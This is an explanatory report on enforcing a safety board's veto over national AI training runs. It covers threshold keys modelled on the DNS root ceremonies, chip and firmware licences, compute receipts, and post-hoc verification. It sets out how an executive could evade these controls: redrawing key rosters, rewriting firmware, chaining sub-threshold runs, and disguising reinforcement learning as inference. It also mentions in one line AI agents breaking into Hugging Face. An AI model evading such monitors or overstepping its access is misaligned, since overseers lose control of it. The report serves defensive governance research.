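
A threshold arrangement has protected one of the internet's most important keys since 2010. The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses, and the root zone is the top level of its records. Digital signatures let computers detect forged records, and trust in those signatures depends on a single key, the root zone's key signing key (KSK). The organisation ICANN is responsible for this key through its IANA function.

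IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "Crypto Officers" to activate the equipment that holds the key. The officers must come from separate organisations and have no affiliation with ICANN, the ICANN subsidiary that operates the key, or Verisign, which signs the root zone from day to day. Seven other people hold shares of the key that encrypts the backups, and any five can recover that key.

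The equipment is at two sites, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California, each with its own seven officers. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists officers for Culpeper from Australia, Sweden, the Czech Republic, the United States, Zimbabwe, Chile and Sri Lanka.

The officers meet at ceremonies, usually four times a year. The root key stays inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant computer that signs without releasing the key. The module is in one safe, and the officers' smart cards are in deposit boxes in another. Each box needs two mechanical keys. A staff member holds one and the officer takes the other home, according to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2024). Three officers insert their cards one at a time and stay as long as the module is active.

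Under its policy, IANA gives every smart card the same PIN, 11223344, and publishes it. Unlike the Minuteman crews' eight zeros, the PIN isn't presented as a secret, and IANA relies on the boxes and the cards for protection.

A typical ceremony produces three months' worth of signatures, and no single signature may be valid for more than 21 days. The officers therefore have to renew their consent regularly, and a training run might similarly need repeated approval.

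The arrangement is a weak veto, however, because its designers worried mainly about losing access to the key. To block a signing at a site, five of its seven officers must refuse, and the operator can then go to the other site. If each officer yielded to pressure with probability 0.5, independently, the operator would get three cards at a given site with probability 0.77, and at one site or the other with probability 0.95.

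The operator's staff also physically hold nearly everything. RIPE NCC (2020) notes that the smart cards remain in the credential safe between ceremonies and that the officers take only their box keys. When the Covid-19 pandemic made travel difficult, ICANN moved the April 2020 ceremony from Virginia to California. According to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020), four officers sent in their box keys and staff acted on their behalf. The staff produced enough signatures for three calendar quarters instead of one.

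The officers had consented to this, and anyone could watch the ceremony online. But according to a presentation by ICANN (2020), the sites were built to operate without the minimum number of officers in a disaster, nobody had properly defined what counted as a disaster, and staff had already drilled open the boxes of two officers who had resigned. Earlier in 2020, when the lock on a safe failed, drilling through it took about 20 hours over two days, according to Kühne.

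This arrangement suits the ceremonies' purpose, which is to guard against thieves and rogue employees and to give the public a reason to trust the key. They were not meant to stop ICANN as a whole. An executive who held a safety board's cards in this way could override the board in a few days, though witnesses and cameras might make it hard to do quietly. The keyholders of a technical veto should therefore keep their own signing devices, well away from the site.

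### When the signers approve the wrong thing

Key holders can be tricked into approving something they did not intend, even if their keys remain secure. In the 2025 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, the people responsible for its funds approved a different transaction from the one they were shown. Requiring more signers does not help much if they all rely on the same false display.

Connolly and colleagues recommend that each participant check a message before signing it, rather than automatically sign whatever arrives. For a payment, each signer might check that the message is properly formed and that the people concerned intend it. The root-zone ceremonies rely on preparation and witnesses. CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) describes how Verisign prepares the list of keys to sign a month or two in advance. The participants,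 who include outside auditors, then gather in one place so they can all follow what happens.

The keyholders of an AI project would at least need to read each request on equipment that the project did not supply. Even then, they would know only the request's description of the training run, and the actual run might be different.

### Who controls the roster

The calculations so far assume a fixed list of holders. Whoever can add, remove or replace keyholders can defeat a threshold scheme without breaking any cryptography.

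Shamir presents the ease of changing membership as an advantage of his method. In the 2-of-3 example, anyone who knows the line can make a share for a fourth person by calculating the next point, f(4) = 27, which is 10 modulo 17. The existing shares keep working, and their holders need not be told. A dealer who had secretly kept the line could do this, as could any two holders who pooled their shares. If two holders did so under pressure, the new share would make a one-time concession permanent.

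Removing a holder is harder, because people can keep copies of their shares. The remedy is to draw a new line through the same secret and give each remaining holder a new share. If the new line is f(x) = 7 + 2x, for instance, holder 3's share changes from 5 to 13. Combining this new share with holder 1's old share of 12 gives 3 instead of the secret, 7. Two old shares still give 7, however, so the change works only if the former holders have destroyed enough of them.

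One person can also hold several shares. Shamir describes a company with a threshold of three in which each ordinary executive has one share, each vice-president has two and the president has three. Any three executives can sign a cheque together, but the president can sign alone. A head of government who held enough shares to meet the threshold alone could truthfully call the arrangement a threshold scheme, but the board would have no veto.

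Under its *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives*, IANA selects the root-zone officers from volunteers. It may dismiss anyone who misses a full year of ceremonies and may retire anyone who has served more than five years. It retires at most one officer per regular ceremony, so that new officers can learn from experienced ones. A similar limit for a safety board would also slow an executive trying to install compliant keyholders. If the executive could replace only one of seven keyholders each quarter and needed three compliant ones, outsiders would have several months to notice and object.

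A more direct way to bypass the holders is to make the machines accept a different public key. In a single data centre this might take one software update, but for the root zone it is slow, because computers all over the world must first accept the new key. The timetable presented at DNS-OARC, a forum for people who run the domain name system, allows 21 months between the publication of a new root key in January 2025 and its first use.

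Chip designers could prevent such an update by fixing the public key in the hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposed chip that stores public keys in memory written during manufacture, though it classes such mechanisms as still needing research and development. The executive could not replace such a key, but if the board lost too many shares, it could not replace the key either.

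Changing the list of holders therefore needs a higher threshold than approving a run. Shamir's method does not provide this, since any m holders who pool their shares can create new ones. A chip that checks FROST signatures could not detect a new holder either, because the public key would stay the same. The chip could instead store a separate public key for each holder and count the signatures, requiring four out of seven to start a run and six out of seven to change the list. Any two holders could then block a change by refusing to sign, but if two keys were lost, the list could never be changed again.

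## Making chips and data centres refuse to run without a licence

Withholding a threshold signature can stop a training run only if the machines will not work without it. The machines check for a signed operating licence, which permits a limited amount of computation and then expires. The strength of the keyholders' veto depends on how often the licence must be renewed and who can alter the part of the machine that checks it.

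### One licence from request to expiry

Suppose a national AI project wants to train a model on 100,000 chips, and any four of five keyholders can approve the run. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes putting the check inside each chip. With that kind of design, a licence would go through roughly these steps:

1. The engineers write a request that describes the run and lists the chips. Each chip generates a fresh random number, which goes into the request.
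2. The keyholders read the request on their own equipment. If four of them agree, they jointly sign a licence containing the random numbers and an allowance, which is the amount of computation each chip may do.
3. Someone takes the licence to the site. A file on a memory stick is enough, so the chips need no connection to the outside world.
4. Each chip checks the signature against the public key stored in it and checks that the random number is the one it generated.
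5. The chips compute, and each one subtracts its work from its allowance.
6. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops until a new licence arrives.

A chip generates a new random number for every renewal. Last week's licence does not match the new number, so the engineers cannot use it again.

Each licence allows a chip a set number of operations instead of expiring on a date. The chip can count its own operations, but it gets the time from equipment that its owner controls, so the owner could give it a false date. However, an unused allowance never expires, so an executive who expected the keyholders to refuse later could stockpile licences while they were still willing to grant them. The chips would therefore have to reject any licence that raised their allowance above a small maximum.

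### Stopping by default

A licence of this kind is fail-closed, meaning the machine stops unless it gets fresh approval. With a stop button, the machine keeps running until somebody presses the button and somebody else obeys.

Members of both parties in Congress proposed an AI shutdown bill in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it considered capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. James (2026) reports in *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* that the department could also order a developer to throttle a model, and that fines could reach $20 million a day. The bill covers models that cost at least $100 million to train.

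Fines that large might well persuade a private company to comply. In a national project, however, the government would be fining itself, and the secretary of homeland security works for the president.

A button wired directly to the machines would not be much better, because its signal would have to travel over the site's own cables, and the executive's staff could unplug them. With a fail-closed chip, unplugging the cables would only keep the next licence from arriving, and the chip would stop when its current licence expired. The board can rely only on that expiry, because cancelling a licence it has already signed works only if the site passes the cancellation on.

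OpenAI's automatic pause for unresolved alerts also stops by default, but the company's managers can change that default.

### How far a run can get after a refusal

If a refusal takes effect only when the current licence expires, the length of the licence determines how long training can continue after the keyholders refuse. Suppose each of the 100,000 chips does 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second. Together they do 4×10^19, so a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. If the keyholders sign a weekly licence and see alarming test results an hour later, the project can still complete about another 24% of the run.

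Shorter licences reduce this leftover but need more signatures. The last column of the table assumes that everyone wants the run to continue, that four of five keyholders must sign each time, and that each keyholder is independently available 95% of the time.

| Licence lasts | Most of the run that can follow a refusal | Approvals needed for the run | Chance that enough keyholders are available every time |
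|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | All of it | 1 | 98% |
| One week | 24% | 5 | 89% |
| One day | 3.5% | 29 | 52% |

A three-month licence gives the keyholders a say over whether the run starts, but none after that. Daily licences give them close control, but with a threshold of four, the run has only a 52% chance of avoiding a stoppage caused by keyholders being ill or on a plane. Lowering the threshold to three raises that chance to 97%, but the executive then needs to win over only three people.

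These are worst cases. If the bad news comes at a random moment, the expected leftover is half as large, about 12% for a weekly licence and 1.7% for a daily one. The leftover can still be a large computation. A full week on this cluster is 2.4×10^25 FLOP, more than twice the threshold above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

Licences measured in days also become weaker as clusters grow. A million chips of the same speed would finish the run in less than three days, well within a weekly licence. An allowance measured in operations avoids this. If the keyholders approved 10^24 FLOP at a time, divided among the listed chips, the project could never do more than 1% of the run after a refusal, however many chips it used. The original 100,000 chips would use up that allowance in about seven hours.

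The run would then need 100 approvals, and nobody can carefully consider a request every seven hours for a month. The keyholders would probably have a computer sign routine renewals unless one of them stepped in, which would turn the licence back into a stop button. It would be better than most stop buttons because it would be on the keyholders' premises rather than the executive's, but a keyholder would still have to notice the danger and act in time.

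### Locks around the chips

The easiest place to put the check is the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to the machines in a data centre. The scheduler already records how many chips each job uses, so it could require a licence only for large jobs. Cloud companies do something similar when they suspend an account or limit how many chips a customer can rent. Ansari classes this kind of control as deployable today, but notes that it does not reach computers on an organisation's own premises. In a national project, an administrator with enough privileges could edit the scheduler or start the job without it, probably within an hour. The check would therefore catch mistakes and disobedient junior staff, but it would not stop a head of government who ordered an administrator to bypass it.

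A power interlock is a switch that cuts off a data centre's electricity when its licence runs out. It would stop every job in the building, whatever the job was for. The equipment is ordinary, but the government's own electricians could wire around it. Ansari's list of 20 hardware mechanisms includes power only as something to monitor.

Network limits are more selective, because the chips in a large run have to exchange data very quickly. One proposal would limit a chip to less than 1 gigabyte per second when it communicates outside a pre-authorised group of chips, called a pod. If the keyholders had to approve each large pod, a refusal would break the cluster into small groups that could still do ordinary work. Ansari rates such limits as speculative if they are built into the chips, but near-term if they are built into the surrounding equipment, meaning that they need engineering but no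 fundamental research. However, a site's owner can replace its switches and cables.

Progress in training methods could also make a network lock less useful. Startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the numbers in the weights) on machines on different continents connected by the ordinary internet. The largest models are much bigger. Nobody has published an analysis of what speed limit would block frontier training without blocking legitimate scientific computing.

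The chips would work without any of these locks, so once the executive's staff have removed the lock or moved the chips to another building, nothing enforces the refusal.

### Locks in the firmware

Firmware is the low-level software that starts a chip and controls its basic functions. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, describes "offline licensing", in which the firmware disables a chip unless it has an unused licence from a regulator. The chip needs three security features that are already fairly common:

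- firmware verification, so that the chip accepts only firmware with the manufacturer's signature
- rollback protection, so that nobody can reinstall an older version that lacks the licence check
- secure memory that keeps its contents when the power is off, so that a restart does not erase the record of used licences

Public documents suggest that Nvidia's H100 has all three features. Petrie estimates that chips with these features could support offline licensing within a year, which makes this the quickest way to add a lock to the chips themselves.

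In a version from RAND, an American research organisation, an unlicensed chip slows to 1% of its normal performance instead of stopping completely. A cluster of 100,000 such chips would do the work of 1,000, and the 29-day run would take nearly eight years. Engineers could still save the weights and look for faults, and the executive could still run a finished model. RAND compares the scheme to Intel On Demand, under which Intel sells processors with some features switched off and customers pay to turn them on. Chip makers therefore already have experience with licences that change what a processor can do after its sale.

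The weak point is the manufacturer. The chip accepts any firmware signed by the manufacturer, so whoever controls the manufacturer's signing key can issue a version without the licence check, and chips running that version no longer need the keyholders' signatures. A head of government might find it easier to pressure one company than four independent keyholders.

Another cheap option is to adapt the H100's existing counters for operations, memory use and communication, so that a licence could set a maximum for each. Ansari considers this the weakest approach against a hostile owner, because the makers designed the counters for finding faults and people can access them through the firmware.

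### Locks in the silicon

Petrie's 2025 design builds the lock into the chip's circuits. Designers would spread thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip, each controlling a piece of logic that the chip needs. When a block's allowance runs out, the block halts that logic, and the resulting faults make the chip useless.

Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, most of them for checking signatures and about 70 for the random-number generator. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Chip designers routinely add ready-made circuits from other companies, so adding these would be standard procedure.

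The factory writes the public key permanently into each block, so the chip maker cannot change the rule after manufacture. This removes the firmware lock's weakest point, but the keyholders could not correct a badly chosen rule either.

A block this simple counts how much work the chip does and cannot distinguish a training run from a weather forecast, so refusing a licence stops all of the chip's work. If the project's chips also run medical research or a missile-warning system, the keyholders may hesitate to refuse, and the executive will have a defensible reason to bypass the block.

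Combining the blocks with a threshold scheme would also take some engineering. The blocks check ECDSA signatures, a widely used type, whereas FROST produces Schnorr signatures, so the designers would have to change either the circuit or the signing method. If every block generated its own random number, 100,000 chips would produce a billion numbers at each renewal. The keyholders could sign a short digest of the whole list, but then each block would need extra circuitry to check that its number was included.

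### A sealed processor beside each chip

A separate processor could enforce more precise rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called flexHEG, which places each AI chip, or a group of them, in a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor". Everything that goes into or out of the AI chip has to pass through this processor, which can read, encrypt or block it.

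The guarantee processors in different enclosures can also prove their identity to one another and combine their records. They could therefore enforce a rule across a whole cluster, such as requiring a licence for any training run above a certain size. If the keyholders refused a run, other work, such as weather forecasting, would continue. One use Petrie and colleagues suggest is making large new runs depend on the approval of several states.

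The hardware's configuration determines who can change the rules. According to the 2025 report, that power could go to anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. An earlier version, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), proposes that each processor accept only firmware that k of n authorised parties have signed. A national project could give its keyholders the authority to sign. If it gave that authority to the project's director instead, the same hardware would not restrain the executive.

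If the keyholders can update the rules, they can correct a mistake or respond to a new training method. But an executive who won over enough keyholders once could also have them sign firmware that permanently removed the licence check, whereas an ordinary licence obtained the same way would last only until its next renewal. Changing the firmware, like changing the list of keyholders, should therefore require more signatures than approving a training run.

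The chips would stop working if they went too long without a firmware update, and both reports give three months as an example. This interval is adjustable, but the keyholders could stop a 29-day run partway through only if the interval were much shorter or the project needed separate licences.

The 2024 report also suggests a safeguard against overbearing rule-makers. Every chip could always revert to a permanently approved firmware version that enforces one basic rule, such as a maximum cluster size. This would also help a safety board, because the executive could not say that the board was shutting down all the government's computing, and would have less reason to attack the lock. But the permitted cluster would have to be too small for the kind of training run the board might want to stop.

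The authors believe that some version of the design is feasible, but early versions might have to compromise on security. The 2024 report describes work on a prototype made from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 per unit. This prototype would not meet all the security requirements. Ansari classes the design as "requires R&D" and adds that nobody has yet worked out how much performance the chips would lose if all their traffic had to pass through another processor.

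### Keeping the weights on locked machines

Even a perfect lock on the project's chips would not stop engineers from copying the half-trained weights to other machines. If the executive had unlocked chips elsewhere, the run could continue there from the point where the board stopped it.

Encryption could stop copied weights from being used on an unlocked cluster. In the flexHEG design, the guarantee processor encrypts the weights before they leave the enclosure, and only approved devices can decrypt them. Whoever controls the list of approved devices can still authorise moving the weights, so that list needs the same protection as the keys.

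Encryption has to be in place before training starts, because any earlier unencrypted copy remains usable. It cannot stop the executive from restarting from scratch on unlocked chips, but the executive would lose all the work already done. In the 29-day example, a stop on day 25 would mean losing 25 days of work.

The technology for keeping weights encrypted is already partly available commercially. "Confidential computing", which the H100 supports, keeps data encrypted outside the processor so that even the machine's operator cannot read it. When the flexHEG report appeared in April 2025, the versions for AI chips did not yet work for jobs spread over several chips, though Nvidia had suggested its next generation would. A year later, Ansari still thought the technology was better suited to checks on a single chip than to large training runs, which use hundreds or thousands of chips.

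### How long a working lock would take

Ansari looked for a prototype of multi-party control over training runs and found none. The paper rates the idea as speculative, its lowest category, for concepts without a clear path to implementation. The open questions include how to manage the keys, how to choose the signatories, what the machines should do when a signatory does not respond, and how much delay the approvals would add.

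This rating applies to the complete system, and some of the parts are much further along. The internet's root zone already relies on threshold approval, and Ansari rates licences that build on existing commercial security hardware as near-term. Locks that could withstand a hostile state with physical access to the chips still require research. A head of government is that kind of opponent, so the near-term rating applies only to locks good enough to stop a smuggler or a careless company.

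Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop metering and licensing circuits built into the chip, and that the circuits would take a further 4 years to become widespread. If the firms had started in December 2026, they would have finished development between mid-2028 and the end of 2030, and the chips would become common between 2032 and 2034.

A national project might not have to wait for the second stage. It buys its own chips, so it could fill one data centre with locked ones as soon as a factory could make enough. The longer period matters because the executive could collect unlocked chips from other agencies or companies until most older chips have worn out or become too slow.

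Firmware licensing could come first, on chips the project already owns, and hardware locks could follow when the project replaces those chips. The licensing would give the keyholders some control within about a year if Petrie's estimate is right, though the chip maker could still undo it.

### What exists at the end of 2026

The closest tool in commercial use is Fleet Intelligence, which lets Nvidia's customers verify the identity and location of their chips but does not disable them. Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI) outside the United States, and said that the tool covered more than 100,000 chips. Fleet Intelligence sends no data directly to Nvidia and cannot identify smuggled chips by itself, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of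 Huang's congressional appearance*.

A safety board could use this kind of tool to confirm that the chips in a project's data centre were the ones on its list. But the board would have to get the reports directly from the chips, not from the customer, which in this case is the government.

Congress is also considering the Chip Security Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Chip makers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached a prohibited user, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. As the Argentine news site Infobae points out, the Act would show where a diverted chip was but would not switch it off. In early December, Eastland reported in Business Standard that the last senior lawmaker whose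 approval was needed had agreed to include the Act in the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed that bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who designed chips when he was a physicist, told Reuters in 2025 that he wanted rules to track chips and stop them from starting up without an export licence. The bill that he and other lawmakers backed that May kept the tracking but not the start-up block, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). A draft examined in CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* prohibited any feature that could disable a chip without due process and left throttling to a later feasibility study.

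Even location tracking met resistance. In March 2026, an industry association that includes Nvidia called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that of course they could do it, but they never put this in writing and the company has not confirmed it. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, says working prototypes already run on H100 chips. If it took this long to agree that chips could report their location, it will probably be harder to agree on making them refuse to work.

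Foster told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that he would try again in the new year with a stricter bill, which would require a licence to operate an advanced chip and require each chip to verify its licence before connecting. This would be a fail-closed lock, and it would push chip makers to build the parts that a safety board needs.

Licensing might still put the wrong people in control. Proposals usually assume that the government grants permission. Petrie's 2024 design has a regulator issue the licences, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that governments and AI developers might adopt licensing if the risks justify it or when they deal with less trusted actors. Under American export law, the Commerce Department, which answers to the president, issues licences for advanced chips. Unless Foster's bill names a more independent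 licensor, the president could switch off everyone else's chips without being subject to the same control.

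## Which training runs need approval, and what the keyholders sign

A lock that stopped all of a project's computing would be hard to justify, so the keyholders need a rule that picks out the training runs that worry them. The machines must also be able to apply that rule without relying on the project's description of its own runs.

Rules usually apply to training runs that use more than a set amount of compute. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, lists several such thresholds. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP and California's SB 53 at 10^26. An American executive order also used 10^26 until January 2025, with a much lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Thresholds in treaty proposals vary more. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which limit total training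 compute, with outright bans starting at between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP.

The laws rely on figures that developers report about themselves. Ansari found in April 2026 that the European Union, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical way to check these figures. In a national project, the person reporting the figures would work for the executive.

### Counting operations

Engineers can estimate a language model's training compute as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and took 3.8×10^25 FLOP to train, which implies about 15.6 trillion tokens. A project that reported only half its parameters or half its tokens would halve its declared compute, so the keyholders need a count of operations from the machines.

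*Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes how to estimate the share of an Nvidia chip's capacity in use by combining its clock speed with an existing counter that records how busy its matrix-multiplication units are. A chip that can do 10^15 FLOP per second and runs at 40% of capacity does 4×10^14. The method works on any job without changes to the software, but a veto would need a counter better protected from the chip's owner.

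The rule also has to define an operation, because an H100 does about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Multiplying each operation by the number of bits gives about the same total in either format, so switching formats gives no advantage.

Adding up a cluster is harder than adding up its chips, because results pass back and forth between them. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose the following method for the sealed processors that would sit beside the AI chips:

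1. Each chip restarts with empty memory, and its processor opens a log with a new identity number and a count of zero.
2. The processor adds the chip's own operations to that count.
3. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the processor sends its whole log along with the data.
4. The receiving processor copies any entries it does not have. If it already has an entry, it keeps the higher count.

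Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, B would report 3,000, and A would add its own 2,000 again and get 5,000. With a separate entry for each chip, A's log shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which makes 3,000. Petrie and Aarne estimate that the log for a cluster of a million chips would be about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data the chips already exchange.

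### Ten runs that are really one

Suppose the keyholders must approve any run above 10^26 FLOP. The project trains a model for 9×10^25 FLOP, saves the weights and declares the run finished, then starts another run from the saved weights. Ten such runs reach 9×10^26 FLOP, nine times the limit, without any approval. On the 100,000-chip cluster described earlier, this would take about 260 days.

The count therefore has to carry over with the weights from one run to the next. In the design by Petrie and colleagues, every intermediate result has a signed receipt for the computation behind it, and a checker can trace the receipts back to the random numbers that training started from. The receipt for the first run's weights would already record 9×10^25 operations, so the second run would hit the limit after another 10^25.

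The project might try to separate the weights from their receipt by taking them out of the cluster and bringing them back as ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that data from outside should either come with an auditor's explanation or wait before the chips may use it. Small amounts could enter without either, as long as the processors kept a running total. The weights of a model the size of Llama 3.1 take up about 800 gigabytes, so they would be hard to pass off as a small amount.

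With a three-month wait between runs, a chain of ten would include nine waits totaling 27 months, which is a long time in an AI race. Rahman calculates that, at current rates of progress, a run lasting more than about four and a half months loses to one that starts later with better chips, better methods and more money.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a simpler check for when a project claims to be training a model from scratch. The project must generate the initial weights with a known random-number generator and a short seed, so that a checker can regenerate them and compare.

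Models that the project trained before the lock was installed would have no receipts, so the keyholders would have to agree on a figure for each of them at installation. They would have to treat any other weights without a receipt as already over the limit.

### What the request contains

An approval should cover one particular run. The request can identify large files by their hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if anyone changes the file.

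| The request states | This prevents the project from |
|---|---|
| The hash of the training program | running a different program |
| The hashes of the training data | adding data the keyholders have not approved |
| The starting weights and their FLOP so far | presenting a continuation as a new run |
| The list of chips | using one approval on two clusters |
| The maximum FLOP | training for longer than agreed |
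| The start and end dates | saving the approval for later |
| The tests due, and when | skipping them |

The Bybit signers approved something other than what their screens showed. Keyholders are protected from the same trick only if the machines themselves compare the hashes and block anything that does not match. Enforcing dates requires a clock that the owner cannot set, which Petrie and Aarne list among their requirements for the sealed processor.

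A matching hash shows that the program is the one in the request, but not what it does. Petrie and Aarne propose that developers declare the mathematical operations in a job, either all in advance or one by one as the chips perform them. The processor could then recompute a random sample and compare the results. Declaring everything in advance suits simple jobs but not "mixture of experts" models, because these send each piece of data to different parts of the network depending on its content. Declaring operations as they happen avoids this problem but would produce perhaps a gigabyte of records per second for 100,000 chips, so the processors would have to summarise them along the way.

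### A fixed limit gets weaker

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years a project needs 10^26 ÷ g^t FLOP to train a model as good as one that took 10^26 FLOP at the start.

| Yearly improvement | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 4.4×10^25 | 2.0×10^25 |
| 3 times | 1.1×10^25 | 1.2×10^24 |
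| 6 times | 2.8×10^24 | 7.7×10^22 |

Rahman uses an improvement rate of 3 times a year for current conditions. The figure comes from a 2024 study of pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of data. Rahman assumes 1.5 times a year if a treaty restricts AI research, which is probably too low for a national project because a veto over one government's machines would not slow research elsewhere. The rate of 6 times a year is a stress test, not a measurement, but a limit should allow for a rate above 3 because the 2024 figure leaves out improvements in later phases of training.

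There is also disagreement about whether to raise or lower the threshold. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the European one from 10^25 to 10^26. Training runs keep growing, so a fixed threshold covers more of them each year. A safety board should therefore expect more work, but this growth doesn't make a 10^25 run any safer, and efficiency gains make a run of that size more dangerous over time.

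*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an expert panel should regularly revise the limit, using a broad set of capability tests. When a model reached a given score with less compute than earlier models needed, the panel would adjust the limit. On the machines, this could be a small change to a settings file, which Petrie and Aarne would allow with fewer signatures than a change to the whole system. A safety board should accept fewer signatures only for lowering the limit, because raising it, like changing the firmware, could free later runs from the keyholders' control.

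The limit cannot fall forever. If it fell by a factor of three each year, it would reach 1.2×10^24 operations after four years, which 1,000 chips could perform in about five weeks. The keyholders would then be judging the work of laboratories across the government. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concludes that no rule can restrict access to a fixed amount of compute indefinitely, and that oversight should concentrate on the newest systems while others prepare defences against those systems' capabilities.

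### Hard cases

**Reinforcement learning.** OpenAI's August 2026 pause covered reinforcement learning, so a lock that missed this kind of training would have missed the run that was paused. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and the weights change to favour the better ones. Much of the computing goes into making the attempts, which looks on the chips like a model answering its users. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer who claims that 80% of a data centre is serving a model when all of it is training one.

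According to Ansari, software that guesses the type of job from power use and network traffic has identified AI training with 95% accuracy on cooperative systems, but nobody has systematically tested it against people trying to fool it. Counting by receipts is more robust because a chip's operations count whenever its output goes into a change to the weights, whether the project calls them training or use. The count might still miss failed attempts whose results a chip never sends anywhere. Another option is to allow unlicensed work only on chips built for running models.

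For reinforcement learning, the project also cannot include hashes of the training data in its request, because the data consist of attempts the model makes during training. Shavit left this problem unsolved. The keyholders could instead approve the tasks and the scoring program, and check the attempts afterwards.

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on a large model's answers, which can give it some of the large model's abilities for a fraction of the compute. Under the receipt method, answers that a large model produced on locked chips would carry that model's count, so a small model trained on them would start above the limit if the large model was above it. This would catch distillation but also a lot of harmless work, such as a spelling checker trained on a few thousand sentences from a large model, so the keyholders would need a quick way to grant exceptions. Answers from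 a model on unlocked chips would have no count, and an auditor would have to establish whether people or a machine had written them.

**Distant sites.** Spreading a run over many sites makes it less efficient, but Rahman's simulations suggest that it is feasible at the sizes named in current law. For locked chips the location hardly matters, because the receipts travel with the data and so the sites are counted as one run. It is harder to find groups of unlocked chips that are each too small to have been registered. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a change to a proposed treaty, which had required registration for any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. The new wording also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, since a site's memory limits the size of the model it can train. MIRI also relies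 on chip tracking, inspections and technicians who report what they have seen, all of which an executive can obstruct at home.

If the keyholders stop a run at 60% of its planned compute, it still leaves a working model, which may already be dangerous. Shavit notes that people can copy a model's weights without being detected and run them on ordinary consumer hardware. A refusal is therefore most useful before the model acquires the ability that worries the keyholders.

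### Checking what the machines did

Until chips can enforce these limits themselves, someone has to check training runs afterwards. Most later work builds on Shavit's proposal for doing this. At random moments, each chip's firmware saves the part of the model then in its memory and records a hash of it. The developer keeps a transcript of the run, which includes the data, the settings and a series of saved weights. An inspector who finds a hash on a chip asks for the matching transcript, then reruns a few short stretches of training, each starting from one set of saved weights, to check whether the result is close to the next set.

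Catching a large training run takes few inspections. For a data centre with 100,000 H100s and a run of about 1.3×10^26 FLOP, Shavit calculates that inspecting 60 chips a year would give a 90% chance of catching the run within a month. Nearly half of the chips would have to work on such a run at full speed for a month, so even a handful picked at random would probably include one of them. The guarantee applies to runs of at least twice the chosen size, so a board that wanted to catch runs of 10^26 FLOP would choose 5×10^25.

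A developer might forge a transcript, and researchers have already shown how to deceive the original version of the test. To counter this, Shavit suggests making the developer record hashes of the data and settings before training begins, when it cannot yet know which weights the chips will save. Shavit also assumes that the developer will break the rule only if it can still appear to comply. Inspections would make it risky for an executive to continue in secret, but an executive willing to override the board openly would turn the inspectors away. That would alert the board, but it would not stop the training.

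Baker and colleagues describe six largely separate ways to check a developer's claims: security features in the chips, devices that record traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. They wrote with rival states in mind. Inside one country, the intelligence agencies and most of the people a board would want to interview answer to the executive. The three technical methods therefore matter more in a national project than in a treaty, but Baker and colleagues expect that developers could get around them until much more research has been done.

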